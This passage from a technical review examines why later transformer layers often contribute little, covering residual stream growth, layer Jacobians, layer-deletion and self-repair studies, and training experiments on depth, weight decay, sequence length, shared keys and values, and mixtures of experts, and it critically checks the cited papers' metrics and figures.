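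Gahtan and colleagues made this kind of comparison systematically, using their own measure of similarity between the residual streams at different layers. For each of their 16 models, they first calculated the similarity expected if the updates had their measured sizes but were uncorrelated. The actual similarity was higher in every model, by 17 to 77 percent. When they included the measured average similarity between updates, the calculation overestimated the similarity of the streams in every model. Most of the extra similarity in trained models therefore comes from updates that resemble one another, rather than from a few very large early updates that dominate the sum.

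Cosine similarity and relative update size can also understate change when a few entries of the stream are large and constant. Csordás and colleagues found that neighboring streams in Llama 3.1 70B often have cosines close to 1, which they attribute to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in a similar direction whatever the token. If a few dimensions held the same large values at every layer and accounted for 90 percent of the stream's squared length, replacing everything else with unrelated content would still leave a cosine of 0.9, an angular distance of only 0.14. A sublayer whose gain shrinks those few dimensions would then receive an almost completely different input. In the same example, an update as long as the rest of the stream would have a relative size of only 0.32.

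Small turns can also add up. Sixteen successive updates, each a tenth as long as the stream entering the first, turn the stream by about 22 degrees if they are perpendicular to it and unrelated to one another, and by 58 degrees if they all point in the same perpendicular direction. In the second case, each layer looks unimportant on its own, although together the layers turn the stream substantially.

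### Jacobians of trained layers

In theory, a layer's Jacobian should approach the identity matrix if the residual stream grows while the layer's weights and gains do not. Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobian, averaged over tokens, for several layers of Llama 2 7B. In deeper layers, the diagonal stood out more and the other entries faded.

Muhtar and colleagues measured the Jacobian's distance from the identity as $\lVert J-I\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J-I$. They trained four models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, all of width 2,048, on 10 billion tokens each, and chose the best of several learning rates for each model. The distance fell with depth. Near the end of each model (layer 10 of 12, 14 of 16, 22 of 24 and 30 of 32), the Jacobian was closer to diagonal in deeper models.

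The trend agrees with the theory, but the plots can make a layer look closer to the identity than it is. In a model of width 4,096, the identity has a Frobenius norm of 64. If every entry of $J-I$ had a size of 0.01, a plot would show little except the diagonal. But the nearly 17 million entries would together have a norm of about 41, almost two thirds that of the identity. Averaging over tokens hides more of the difference, because an entry that is 0.5 for half of the tokens and −0.5 for the rest averages to zero.

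*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the non-identity part has a share of 0.963 in the early layers and 0.518 in the late ones. If this part is unrelated to the identity, it is about 3.6 times as large as the identity in the early layers and 0.6 times as large in the late ones. A small random change to the stream entering a late layer would then produce an added change about 0.6 times as long, which is a much weaker response than in the early layers but still substantial.

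The calculation behind these values takes the stream of the last token in each of 1,000 texts and passes it through the layer with no other tokens present. Attention can then use only that token, so the values leave out what the layer would take from the rest of the text and may overstate the token's influence on itself.

The paper also compares OLMo 3 7B before and after training. At random initialization, nearly all layers' Jacobians were almost symmetric, with eigenvalues close to 1, like those of the identity. On a scale where 1 means symmetric and 0.016 means the input and output directions are unrelated, the middle layers fell from 0.95 to 0.65 during training and the late layers from 0.98 to 0.86. Training therefore moved this model's late layers away from the identity, but less far than the other layers.

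The final layer of a trained model can be very different from the identity. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* calculates an effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a matrix spreads its strength. The last layer of untrained OLMo 3 had an effective rank of about 4,006, close to the 4,096 of the identity at the width of these models. The last layer of trained Llama 3.1 8B had about 436, so it responds much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. This is consistent with the rise in update size that Csordás and colleagues saw in the last few layers of the Llama models.

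### Large constant updates and small decisive ones

A layer can write a large update that hardly depends on the text. The massive activations of Llama 2 7B are an extreme case, because the model needs them but still works when they are fixed at their average values. The update that writes them has an enormous relative size, but a stored constant could replace most of it. Subtracting each layer's average update before computing relative size would reveal such cases. A Jacobian ignores constants, so a layer that writes mostly a constant looks idle by that measure even if the model needs the constant.

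Conversely, a short update can decide the prediction. Suppose the normalized final stream has length 64 and token B's score is 0.5 higher than token A's, which gives A a 38 percent chance if the choice is between the two. An update of relative size 0.05 has length 3.2 on this scale. If the two tokens' output vectors differ by a vector of length 1, and the update points entirely along that difference toward A, it raises A's score relative to B's by 3.2. A's chance rises to 94 percent, while the stream turns by less than 3 degrees.

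Real models form much of their prediction in layers with small updates. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens, which feeds the stream at an intermediate layer into the model's final normalization and output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting prediction began to approach the final one around the middle layer, about where the updates shrink. Hu and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the five most likely tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30 percent. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, this was layer 59 of 64, 13 layers after the cosine changed sign.

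Hu and colleagues call their logit-lens measures somewhat unstable. A poor match between an intermediate layer's logit-lens prediction and the final output could mean either that the model has not yet computed the answer or that it represents the answer in directions that the output matrix does not read. In both cases, later layers must update the residual stream before the model can output the right token.

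## Removing, swapping and replacing layers

The size and direction of a layer's update are not enough to determine whether a model needs that layer. Researchers therefore also delete, swap or replace layers in trained models and measure how much worse the models get.

### Deleting many layers to shrink a model

In 2024, two groups tried to shrink language models by deleting whole layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed as many as half of the layers with little loss of accuracy on MMLU. However, accuracy on HellaSwag and the math problems of GSM8K fell as soon as they removed any layers.

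Gromov and colleagues suggested that deep layers might serve complicated computation such as reasoning, or might matter whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers. They favored the first explanation because deleting deep layers did about as little harm when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions as it did on ordinary MMLU. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. HellaSwag mostly tests common sense, yet performance on it dropped immediately. The unpruned model also scored well below its usual 69 percent on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning, so the extra tokens may have contributed little to its answers.

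The second group, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked layers by *block influence*, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right]$$

with the average taken over tokens and texts. Deleting layers that scored low on this measure cut parameters and computation by about a quarter and preserved up to about 90 percent of performance.

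Block influence depends only on the angle by which a layer turns the residual stream. A perpendicular update of relative size 0.3 gives a score of 0.04, and one of relative size 0.1 gives 0.005. The result therefore supports the idea that deleting layers with small relative updates harms performance least, although a loss of a tenth is not negligible.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* offers a different reason why late layers may be removable. Some attention heads attend mostly to the first token. These heads are mostly in the deeper layers, and removing them changed accuracy little. Since the first token's residual stream usually does not vary between texts, a head that attends to little else writes nearly the same vector every time. Such a head would be dispensable even if the residual stream did not grow.

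### Single deletions in pre-norm and post-norm models

Sun and colleagues deleted single layers and found that late layers contributed little in pre-norm models, as did early layers in the post-norm BERT-Large. Deleting a deep layer from a pre-norm model sometimes raised its MMLU score, and larger models had more layers that could be deleted without hurting performance much.

The comparison with BERT-Large doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because BERT is an older kind of model that does not generate text, and Sun and colleagues tested it on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They therefore trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalization sits, and tested both on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Deleting almost any layer after the first barely lowered the pre-norm model's score, while the post-norm model behaved like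 BERT-Large.

Small models score not far above chance on this benchmark, which limits how much deleting layers can lower their scores. A pre-norm model of 250 million parameters answered 40 percent of the questions correctly after fine-tuning, when guessing would give about 25 percent. The post-norm model had a similarly narrow margin, but deleting its late layers still clearly lowered its score. The comparison therefore shows that the position of the normalization affects which layers can be deleted from a small model without much harm. It does not show that variance growth is the reason, because the two designs also differ in how gradients and early updates pass through the model.

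### The causal, permutation and usefulness scores

Muhtar and colleagues summarize a whole model with three numbers. The *causal score* starts from the effect of skipping layer $s$ on the update of a later layer $l$:

$$C(s,l)=\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the stream in the model that skips layer $s$. If layer $l$ normally writes $(3,4)$ and writes $(3,1)$ after the skip, the change has length 3 and the original update has length 5, so $C=0.6$. For a model with $N$ layers, the score averages these effects over all later layers and then over all skipped layers:

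$$S_{\text{causal}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{N-s}\sum_{l=s+1}^{N}C(s,l)$$

The *permutation score* uses the loss $\mathcal L$ of the intact model and the loss after swapping layers $i$ and $j$:

$$S_{\text{perm}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|\mathcal L-\mathcal L_{\text{swap}(i,j)}|}{|\mathcal L|}$$

For the *usefulness score*, Muhtar and colleagues fit the best linear map from each layer's inputs to its outputs. With $\mathcal L_l^{\text{lin}}$ for the loss after the map replaces layer $l$, the score is the fraction of layers for which

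$$\frac{\mathcal L_l^{\text{lin}}}{\mathcal L}>1+\alpha,\qquad \alpha=0.1$$

Take a model with three layers and a loss of 2.0, and suppose the tests give the following results.

| Test | Results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a layer | $C(1,2)=0.8$, $C(1,3)=0.4$, $C(2,3)=0.2$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{0.6+0.2+0}{3}=0.15$ |
| Swap two layers | Loss 3.0 (layers 1 and 2), 2.8 (1 and 3), 2.06 (2 and 3) | $\frac{0.5+0.4+0.03}{3}=0.31$ |
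| Replace a layer with a linear map | Loss 4.0 (layer 1), 2.1 (layer 2), 2.3 (layer 3) | $\frac23=0.67$ |

Layer 3 adds nothing to the causal score because no layer follows it, but it still counts as useful. The causal score measures how much layers build on one another and excludes what a layer contributes directly to the prediction.

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ makes it harder to compare models of different depth. If every skip changed every later update by the same proportion in a 12-layer and a 32-layer model, the deeper model's causal score would be about 35 percent lower. The formula may therefore explain part of the decline that Muhtar and colleagues found in deeper models.

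The usefulness score depends heavily on its threshold. At a loss of 2.7, which is typical of the 16-layer models that Muhtar and colleagues trained, a 10 percent increase in loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.31. A layer can therefore raise perplexity by 30 percent when a linear map replaces it and still not count as useful. Muhtar and colleagues defend the threshold by saying that most layers fall far above or far below it, but in a 16-layer model that they trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, 14 layers passed a threshold of 5 percent, 12 passed 10 percent and 10 passed 20 percent. A quarter of the layers lay between 5 and 20 percent. The ranking of their models changed little with the threshold, so the score is better suited to comparing models, as they also do across different degrees of sparsity, than to counting wasted layers.

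### Late layers refine the current prediction

The causal score comes from a test by Csordás and colleagues, who found that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B matter little for later updates but about as much as early ones for the current prediction. They recorded the largest effect $C(s,l)$ over all the tokens of ten GSM8K problems, not the average, because a late layer may matter only rarely. For the prediction, they measured how far each skip moved the vector of next-token probabilities.

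A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens, so any effect had to pass through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on the computations for later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, and it changed the predictions for those tokens much less than skipping an early layer did.

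Part of this decline comes from how the test works, because a layer can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. Layer 70 of 80 has ten layers above it, and the last layer has none. This does not explain why the effect is already weak just past the middle, when about 40 layers remain.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's stream at a given layer with an average stream, which removes the information specific to that token, and checked whether the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, replacing any token's stream affected the answer until about the middle of the model and had little effect after that. The first half of the model therefore seems to gather information from the text, and the second half to use it to refine the next-token probabilities. This fits the earlier observation that the logit lens starts to approach the final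 prediction around the middle layer.

Qwen 3 8B and 14B showed the same pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers also had little effect on later tokens, but the early layers seemed to work independently of one another. The model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, and most of this happened in a single layer.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that deleting late layers hardly mattered. The difference may come from the measures. MMLU accuracy is an average over a whole exam, and it changes only if a deletion changes which of the four answers ranks first. Csordás and colleagues report the largest change in probability, so one strongly affected token is enough to make a layer look important. Both results could hold if late layers had little effect on most predictions and a large effect on a few.

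Csordás and colleagues call it wasteful to use depth to refine the output distribution, because most practical tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens. But pretraining rewards a model for getting the whole distribution right, so refining it is part of what the model learned to do. They also found that, among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored better even after they controlled for residual stream and MLP width. This is only a correlation, since newer models may be both deeper and better trained, but it doesn't support the idea that extra layers do nothing.

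They argue that extra depth does not bring new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more, smaller steps. They also computed the average position of the layers that affect later tokens, weighted by the size of the effect. This average was no deeper for harder math problems or for questions that require linking more facts. The linear-map result is the weaker of the two because it covers only one pair of models.

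### Protein language models

Protein language models apply the same architecture to chains of amino acids instead of text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the layer-skipping tests on 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, as language models do. Others fill in masked positions or learn to reconstruct a corrupted sequence step by step.

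Models that read a sequence in both directions have no later tokens, so Siji and colleagues adapted the test. They masked 15 percent of the positions, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions and measured the effect on the masked positions outside that subset. In most families, skipping a late layer had little effect on the rest of the computation. In ESM2, a family of masked models, this pattern became clear at 150 million parameters and strengthened as the models grew. At 15 billion parameters, the model could skip many of the layers in its second half with little effect on later layers.

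They also compared predictions from every layer with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, from 217 experiments. The larger ESM2 models performed well by the middle layers and improved slowly after that, while the smaller ones kept improving throughout. The late layers of large protein models thus seem to refine predictions, much as late layers do in language models.

Two families depart from the pattern:

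- ESM3, which also takes a protein's three-dimensional structure as input, had its weakest layers early in the model. Its representations of sequence and structure were very similar through the first 60 percent of the layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly align the two kinds of input, and that the main computation comes later.
- ProGen3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP's parameters. Its late layers were also weak, but the effect did not grow with model size.

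The study extends the finding to other data and training objectives, but it does not measure the norm or variance of the residual stream, so it cannot link weak layers to growth. Accumulation would weaken the last layers most, but ESM3's weak layers come first, so where a model's weak layers fall must depend on more than accumulation.

### One layer or many, and which task

Small changes in the stream's direction can add up across layers, so deleting one layer does not show how many layers a model can lose together. *FoldGPT* (2024) measured the cosine similarity of the stream before and after single layers and groups of consecutive layers. For most single middle layers, the similarity was above 0.9. It stayed above 0.8 across several consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, but across only two in the much smaller TinyLlama.

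Like small angular distances, these cosines allow sizable updates. At a cosine of 0.9, an update perpendicular to the stream is almost half as long as the stream. *FoldGPT* also reports that ShortGPT's method significantly reduces performance when it removes groups of layers. The number of layers that can be removed one at a time is therefore an upper estimate of how many can be removed together.

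The choice of task matters as much. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) deleted layers across several tasks, metrics and model families. Early layers mattered most for retrieval and for the likelihood the model assigns to text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text. The likelihood result conflicts with the view that late layers refine probabilities, unless late layers make large corrections on a few tokens, which an average likelihood would mostly hide. Those tokens could still determine whether a calculation is correct.

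### How later layers compensate for a deletion

If later layers partly compensate for a deleted layer, the test understates what that layer contributes in the intact model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They tested it on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a particular athlete plays.

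They measured a layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next token, with every other output unchanged. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recompute all later layers. This replacement has a typical size but lacks the relevant information.

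For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large if later layers depended on the missing output. There were two reasons. First, a later attention sublayer often increased its own contribution. In one example, attention in layer 20 made up for part of the loss after the replacement in layer 18, while the other attention sublayers barely changed. Second, some late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the attention output that raised it was gone.

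Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost score, but it was never complete. McGrath and colleagues had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the model did not learn to compensate by training with parts missing.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) later found a similar pattern in undamaged models by comparing the updates of neighboring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each update tended to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer strengthened or weakened its correction to match.

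If two neighboring updates have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Deleting the first layer should also remove most of that correction, so the residual stream loses only about 80 percent of the first update. Such corrections also slow the growth of variance. For 32 updates of variance 1, with a correlation of −0.2 between neighbors and none between other pairs, the total variance is 19.6, compared with 32 if all the updates were uncorrelated. A residual stream whose variance grows slowly can therefore contain many layers that partly undo one another.

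Whether compensation weakens the case for redundancy depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is a smaller model, only the total effect of deleting a layer matters, so a layer that others compensate for can be removed. Testing whether a layer's output was too small relative to the residual stream to matter also requires measuring its direct effect. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, the layer is removable because other layers can compensate for its absence, and limiting the variance would not necessarily change that.

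### The part that comes from the final normalization

Some of the compensation does not require any layer to respond. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They define *self-repair* as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

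The final normalization divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution to the scores grows. For a head whose output feeds only into the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

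where logit is the correct token's original score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the divisor falls by 2 percent, so that $S/S'\approx1.02$. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The change of divisor has made up for 38 percent of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M and measured the normalization divisor on the tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. The divisor fell in 91 percent of cases when the replacement came from another text, and in every case when it was zeros. Averaged over heads and models, the normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication, because individual values varied so much that they had to cap each one between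 0 and 100 percent. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The measurements also concern single heads, and the share for whole layers could differ.

This mechanism links deletion tests to the growth of the stream. For a deleted last layer, $S/S'$ is the factor by which that layer had lengthened the stream. A last layer with a relative update size of 0.3 at right angles to the stream lengthens it by 4.4 percent, so deleting it raises all the remaining scores by 4.4 percent. If the same layer's update points slightly against the stream, with a cosine of −0.15, the length does not change, and the remaining scores do not rise to compensate for the deletion. Two layers that turn the stream by almost the same angle can therefore look unequally important in a deletion test, because one lengthens the stream and the other does not.

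The normalization can hide only some kinds of damage. It multiplies the scores of all tokens by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first. In the example above, suppose a competing token has a score of 9 and the head contributes nothing to it, so the correct token leads by 1 in the intact model. After the deletion, the scores are 9.69 and 9.18, and the lead is 0.51. Without the change of divisor, the lead would have been 0.5. The normalization recovered 38 percent of the lost score but only 2 percent of the lost lead. Measures based on a token's score or on the loss can therefore understate the damage, but this effect does not change the results of an accuracy test such as MMLU when the deleted layer is the last one.

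Other self-repair comes from individual neurons in the MLPs. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last MLP often made up for more than 10 percent of the direct effect of a head removed from the layer before. On some tokens the model overcompensated, and the correct token's score rose after the removal. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that the model did not seem to compensate for heads that copy a pattern from earlier in the text, so a deletion test may be more accurate for some functions than for others.

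Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding replacement with zeros, which changes the stream's length the most, or keeping the divisor at its original value during the test. Sun, Csordás, Muhtar and their colleagues skipped layers, which is the same as replacing a layer's whole update with zeros. Repeating their tests with the original divisors would show how much of the apparent redundancy comes from the change in the stream's length.

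## Training experiments that change depth and variance

To study how variance and layer redundancy change together, Muhtar and colleagues trained pre-norm models from scratch under different settings. They recorded the variance of the last layer's output and the causal, permutation and usefulness scores, which are all higher when layers matter more. They trained every model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text.

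### Adding layers at a fixed width

The first experiment varied only the number of layers, using the four models whose Jacobians Muhtar and colleagues measured. All four had the same width and were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The variance after the last layer rose with depth. In the table, a layer counts as effective if replacing it with a linear map raises the loss by more than 10 percent.

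| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Ineffective layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 | 24.2% |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 | 25.2% |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 | 26.4% |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 | 27.5% |

These counts imply usefulness scores of 1.00 for 12 layers and 0.56 for 32, but the text of the same paper gives 0.75 and 0.53. Those scores would mean 9 effective layers out of 12 and 17 out of 32. The 0.75 may belong to a 16-layer model, since the paper gives that score for one elsewhere. Usefulness falls between 12 and 32 layers in both versions, by 44 percent according to the counts and by 29 percent according to the text.

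Going from 12 to 32 layers added only 6 effective layers. The deepest model had the most variance and the smallest share of effective layers, but it also had the lowest perplexity and the best score on all four benchmarks. It needed about two and a half times the parameters to lower perplexity by 1.8 percent.

The gain may be small partly because the larger models had too little data. The 12-layer model was trained on about 11 tokens per parameter and the 32-layer model on about 4, while Wang and colleagues used 20, following a common rule for balancing model size and data. The share of effective layers may also fall for a reason other than variance. If a deeper model spreads similar work over more steps, replacing any single layer does less harm, and fewer layers pass a fixed threshold.

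A fairer test of depth keeps the number of parameters constant by making the deeper model narrower. Wang and colleagues did this at about 400 million parameters, tuning the learning rate separately. The loss of ordinary pre-norm models rose steadily from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. Muhtar and colleagues saw a similar effect at 1.2 billion parameters, where doubling the depth lowered average benchmark accuracy by half a point. The two groups share an author, Shiwei Liu, but trained separate models. Neither result isolates the effect of variance, because a narrower stream can also hold less information about each token.

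### Weight decay

At each training step, weight decay shrinks every affected weight by multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. The optimizer then applies its usual gradient-based update. At Muhtar and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no gradient-based updates would halve in about 6,900 steps if $\lambda$ were 0.1, and in about 230 steps if it were 3.

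They trained five 16-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Stronger decay lowered the last-layer variance throughout.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
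| 3.0 | 773.42 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

At values up to 0.1, lower variance came with better predictions and higher scores. At 1.0 and above, variance fell below 25 but predictions got worse, and at 3.0 the model failed completely. Muhtar and colleagues call this over-dampening and conclude that one must balance variance control against the model's capacity.

Their theoretical argument treats the gradient as random noise with mean zero and variance at most $\sigma_G^2$, independent of the weights. After $t$ steps, the variance of the weights then satisfies

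$$\mathrm{Var}(W_t)\le(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,\mathrm{Var}(W_0)+\frac{\eta^2\sigma_G^2}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2}$$

The first term is what remains of the initial weights, and the second is the noise that training keeps adding. For small $\eta\lambda$ the second term is close to $\eta\sigma_G^2/(2\lambda)$, so making the decay ten times stronger makes the term about ten times smaller. But the model learns nothing from a gradient that averages zero, and in this setting the expected weights decay to zero. The bound explains why random weight changes stay small, but it explains little about the learned, consistent changes that produce aligned updates.

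Weight decay may also lower variance partly by rescaling the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, multiplying the embedding and every update by the same factor changes the stream's variance but not the model's predictions, and weight decay pushes the matrices that write to the stream toward smaller values. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) describes more generally how, when a normalization follows a set of weights, decay can keep shrinking them without a comparable change in what the model computes. Real transformers meet that condition only approximately.

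The measure of sparsity has the same weakness. Muhtar and colleagues count the share of weights smaller in magnitude than a fixed threshold, such as 0.01. If a matrix's weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the usual value at initialization, 38 percent fall below that threshold. If every weight halves, 68 percent do, although no connection has disappeared and the weights' relative strengths are unchanged. A rescaled model would therefore have lower variance and greater "sparsity" while computing the same function.

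Rescaling alone cannot explain the results, because it would have left all three scores and the perplexity unchanged. But it can affect training indirectly. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, takes steps whose size depends little on gradient size, so a smaller matrix changes by a larger fraction at each step. All five models used the same learning rate. Moderate decay may have helped by raising the effective learning rate, and strong decay may have raised it too far. *Weight-norm Criticality* also reports that stronger decay caused more frequent jumps in the loss across several designs, including pre-norm. Tuning the learning rate separately for each decay strength and comparing relative update sizes would help separate these effects.

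Figliolia and Millidge, like Csordás and colleagues, expect weight decay to weaken late layers, because it penalizes the larger weights those layers would need to keep up with a growing residual stream. In the experiments of Muhtar and colleagues, however, all three scores improved as weight decay increased from 0 to 0.1. These scores average over all layers, so the improvement may not have come from the late ones.

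The benefit of weight decay may also depend on how long the models train. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary 1-billion-parameter language models with and without weight decay on 96 billion tokens, each seen once. Weight decay did not help, and the loss fell faster without it. When the models instead saw 1 billion tokens 96 times, removing weight decay severely hurt performance on new text. Muhtar and colleagues trained on 5 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many, so their 5 percent improvement in perplexity may not carry over to longer runs.

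### Longer training sequences

Muhtar and colleagues next trained the 16-layer model on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens. The variance fell as the sequences grew longer, but the model improved only up to about 2,048 tokens.

| Sequence length | Approximate training steps | Perplexity | Causal score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76,000 | 18.51 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 512 | 38,000 | 15.71 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
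| 1,024 | 19,000 | 14.77 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 2,048 | 9,500 | 14.51 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 4,096 | 4,800 | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 8,192 | 2,400 | 16.30 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

The permutation score, which the table leaves out, rose from 0.41 at 256 tokens to 0.50 at 2,048 and was 0.49 at 8,192. The paper gives 0.81 for 4,096 tokens, probably a misprint for 0.51. In its experiment on shared keys and values, it gives 0.51 for a model with the same settings and the same perplexity of 14.52.

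Their explanation is that training on longer texts makes attention sparser, so that most tokens get almost no weight. On the same held-out texts, models trained on longer sequences did give more tokens a weight near zero, and they had lower attention entropy, meaning more concentrated attention. This held at every evaluation length tested.

Concentrated attention need not lower variance, though. Their own theorem treats an attention output as a weighted average of $T$ independent values with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, the variance of the output is

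$$\mathrm{Var}=\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_i^2$$

If attention spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens, the variance is $\sigma^2/1000$. If it concentrates evenly on 10 of them, the variance is $\sigma^2/10$, a hundred times larger. In this formula, longer sequences lower the variance only if attention spreads over the added tokens, so the sparsity that Muhtar and colleagues measured works against the reduction the theorem predicts. They note that the theorem covers only the averaging effect and does not prove that longer contexts make attention sparse.

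The number of steps may be a simpler explanation for some of the results. Each step used 256 sequences and every model saw 5 billion tokens, so the model with the longest sequences trained for about 2,400 steps and the one with the shortest for about 76,000. Warmup took the first 1,000 steps of every run, which was 1 percent of the shortest-sequence run and 42 percent of the longest-sequence run. The poor result at 8,192 tokens may therefore come from too little optimization, although Muhtar and colleagues attribute it to over-dampening.

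The long-sequence models also trained for fewer steps, which could explain some of their lower variance, since their weights had less time to grow. Muhtar and colleagues aligned the variance curves to the run with the fewest steps. If this means they compared the models at the same step, it only partly corrects for the difference, because by then a long-sequence model has seen more tokens and is further along its learning-rate schedule. The first token's extreme activations may also account for part of the drop, if Muhtar and colleagues measured each model at its training length.

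### Shared keys and values

In attention, each head compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can read, then averages their values, weighted by the results. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values. Muhtar and colleagues compared models with 16, 4 and 1 sets, all with 16 query heads and sequences of 4,096 tokens. The last-layer variance with one set was about half that with 16.

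| Sets of keys and values | Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity | Permutation score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.18 billion | 5.0 billion | 14.52 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.08 billion | 5.35 billion | 14.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.05 billion | 5.6 billion | 14.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The models with more sharing trained on extra tokens so that all three used the same amount of computation. The model with a single set therefore trained on 12 percent more text, which may explain its slightly better perplexity. The usefulness score rose from 13 to 14 of 16 layers. In other experiments, a 16-layer model with the same architecture, initialization, weight decay and sequence length had 12 effective layers in one table and 13 in another, so a difference of one layer is too small to interpret. The rise in the permutation score is more reliable.

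Muhtar and colleagues argue that averaging the outputs of several independent heads reduces variance. But heads that share values are less independent than heads with their own, so sharing should weaken this effect. The measured drop in variance with shared values therefore needs a different explanation, such as a change in how training shapes the remaining weights.

### Mixtures of experts

Muhtar and colleagues matched two mixture-of-experts models, whose layers send each token to only a few of many small MLPs, with ordinary (dense) models that use roughly the same number of parameters per token.

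| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Perplexity | Causal score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion | 17.56 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Mixture of experts | 2 billion | 0.4 billion | 15.89 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Dense | 1 billion | 1 billion | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mixture of experts | 7 billion | 1 billion | 13.82 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The variance was about 6 times lower in the smaller mixture and 3 times lower in the larger one. Perplexity fell by 1.67 and 0.70, less than the "over 2" in the paper's text. The two mixtures had five and seven times as many parameters as their dense counterparts, so they could store more knowledge and would be expected to predict better even if variance played no role.

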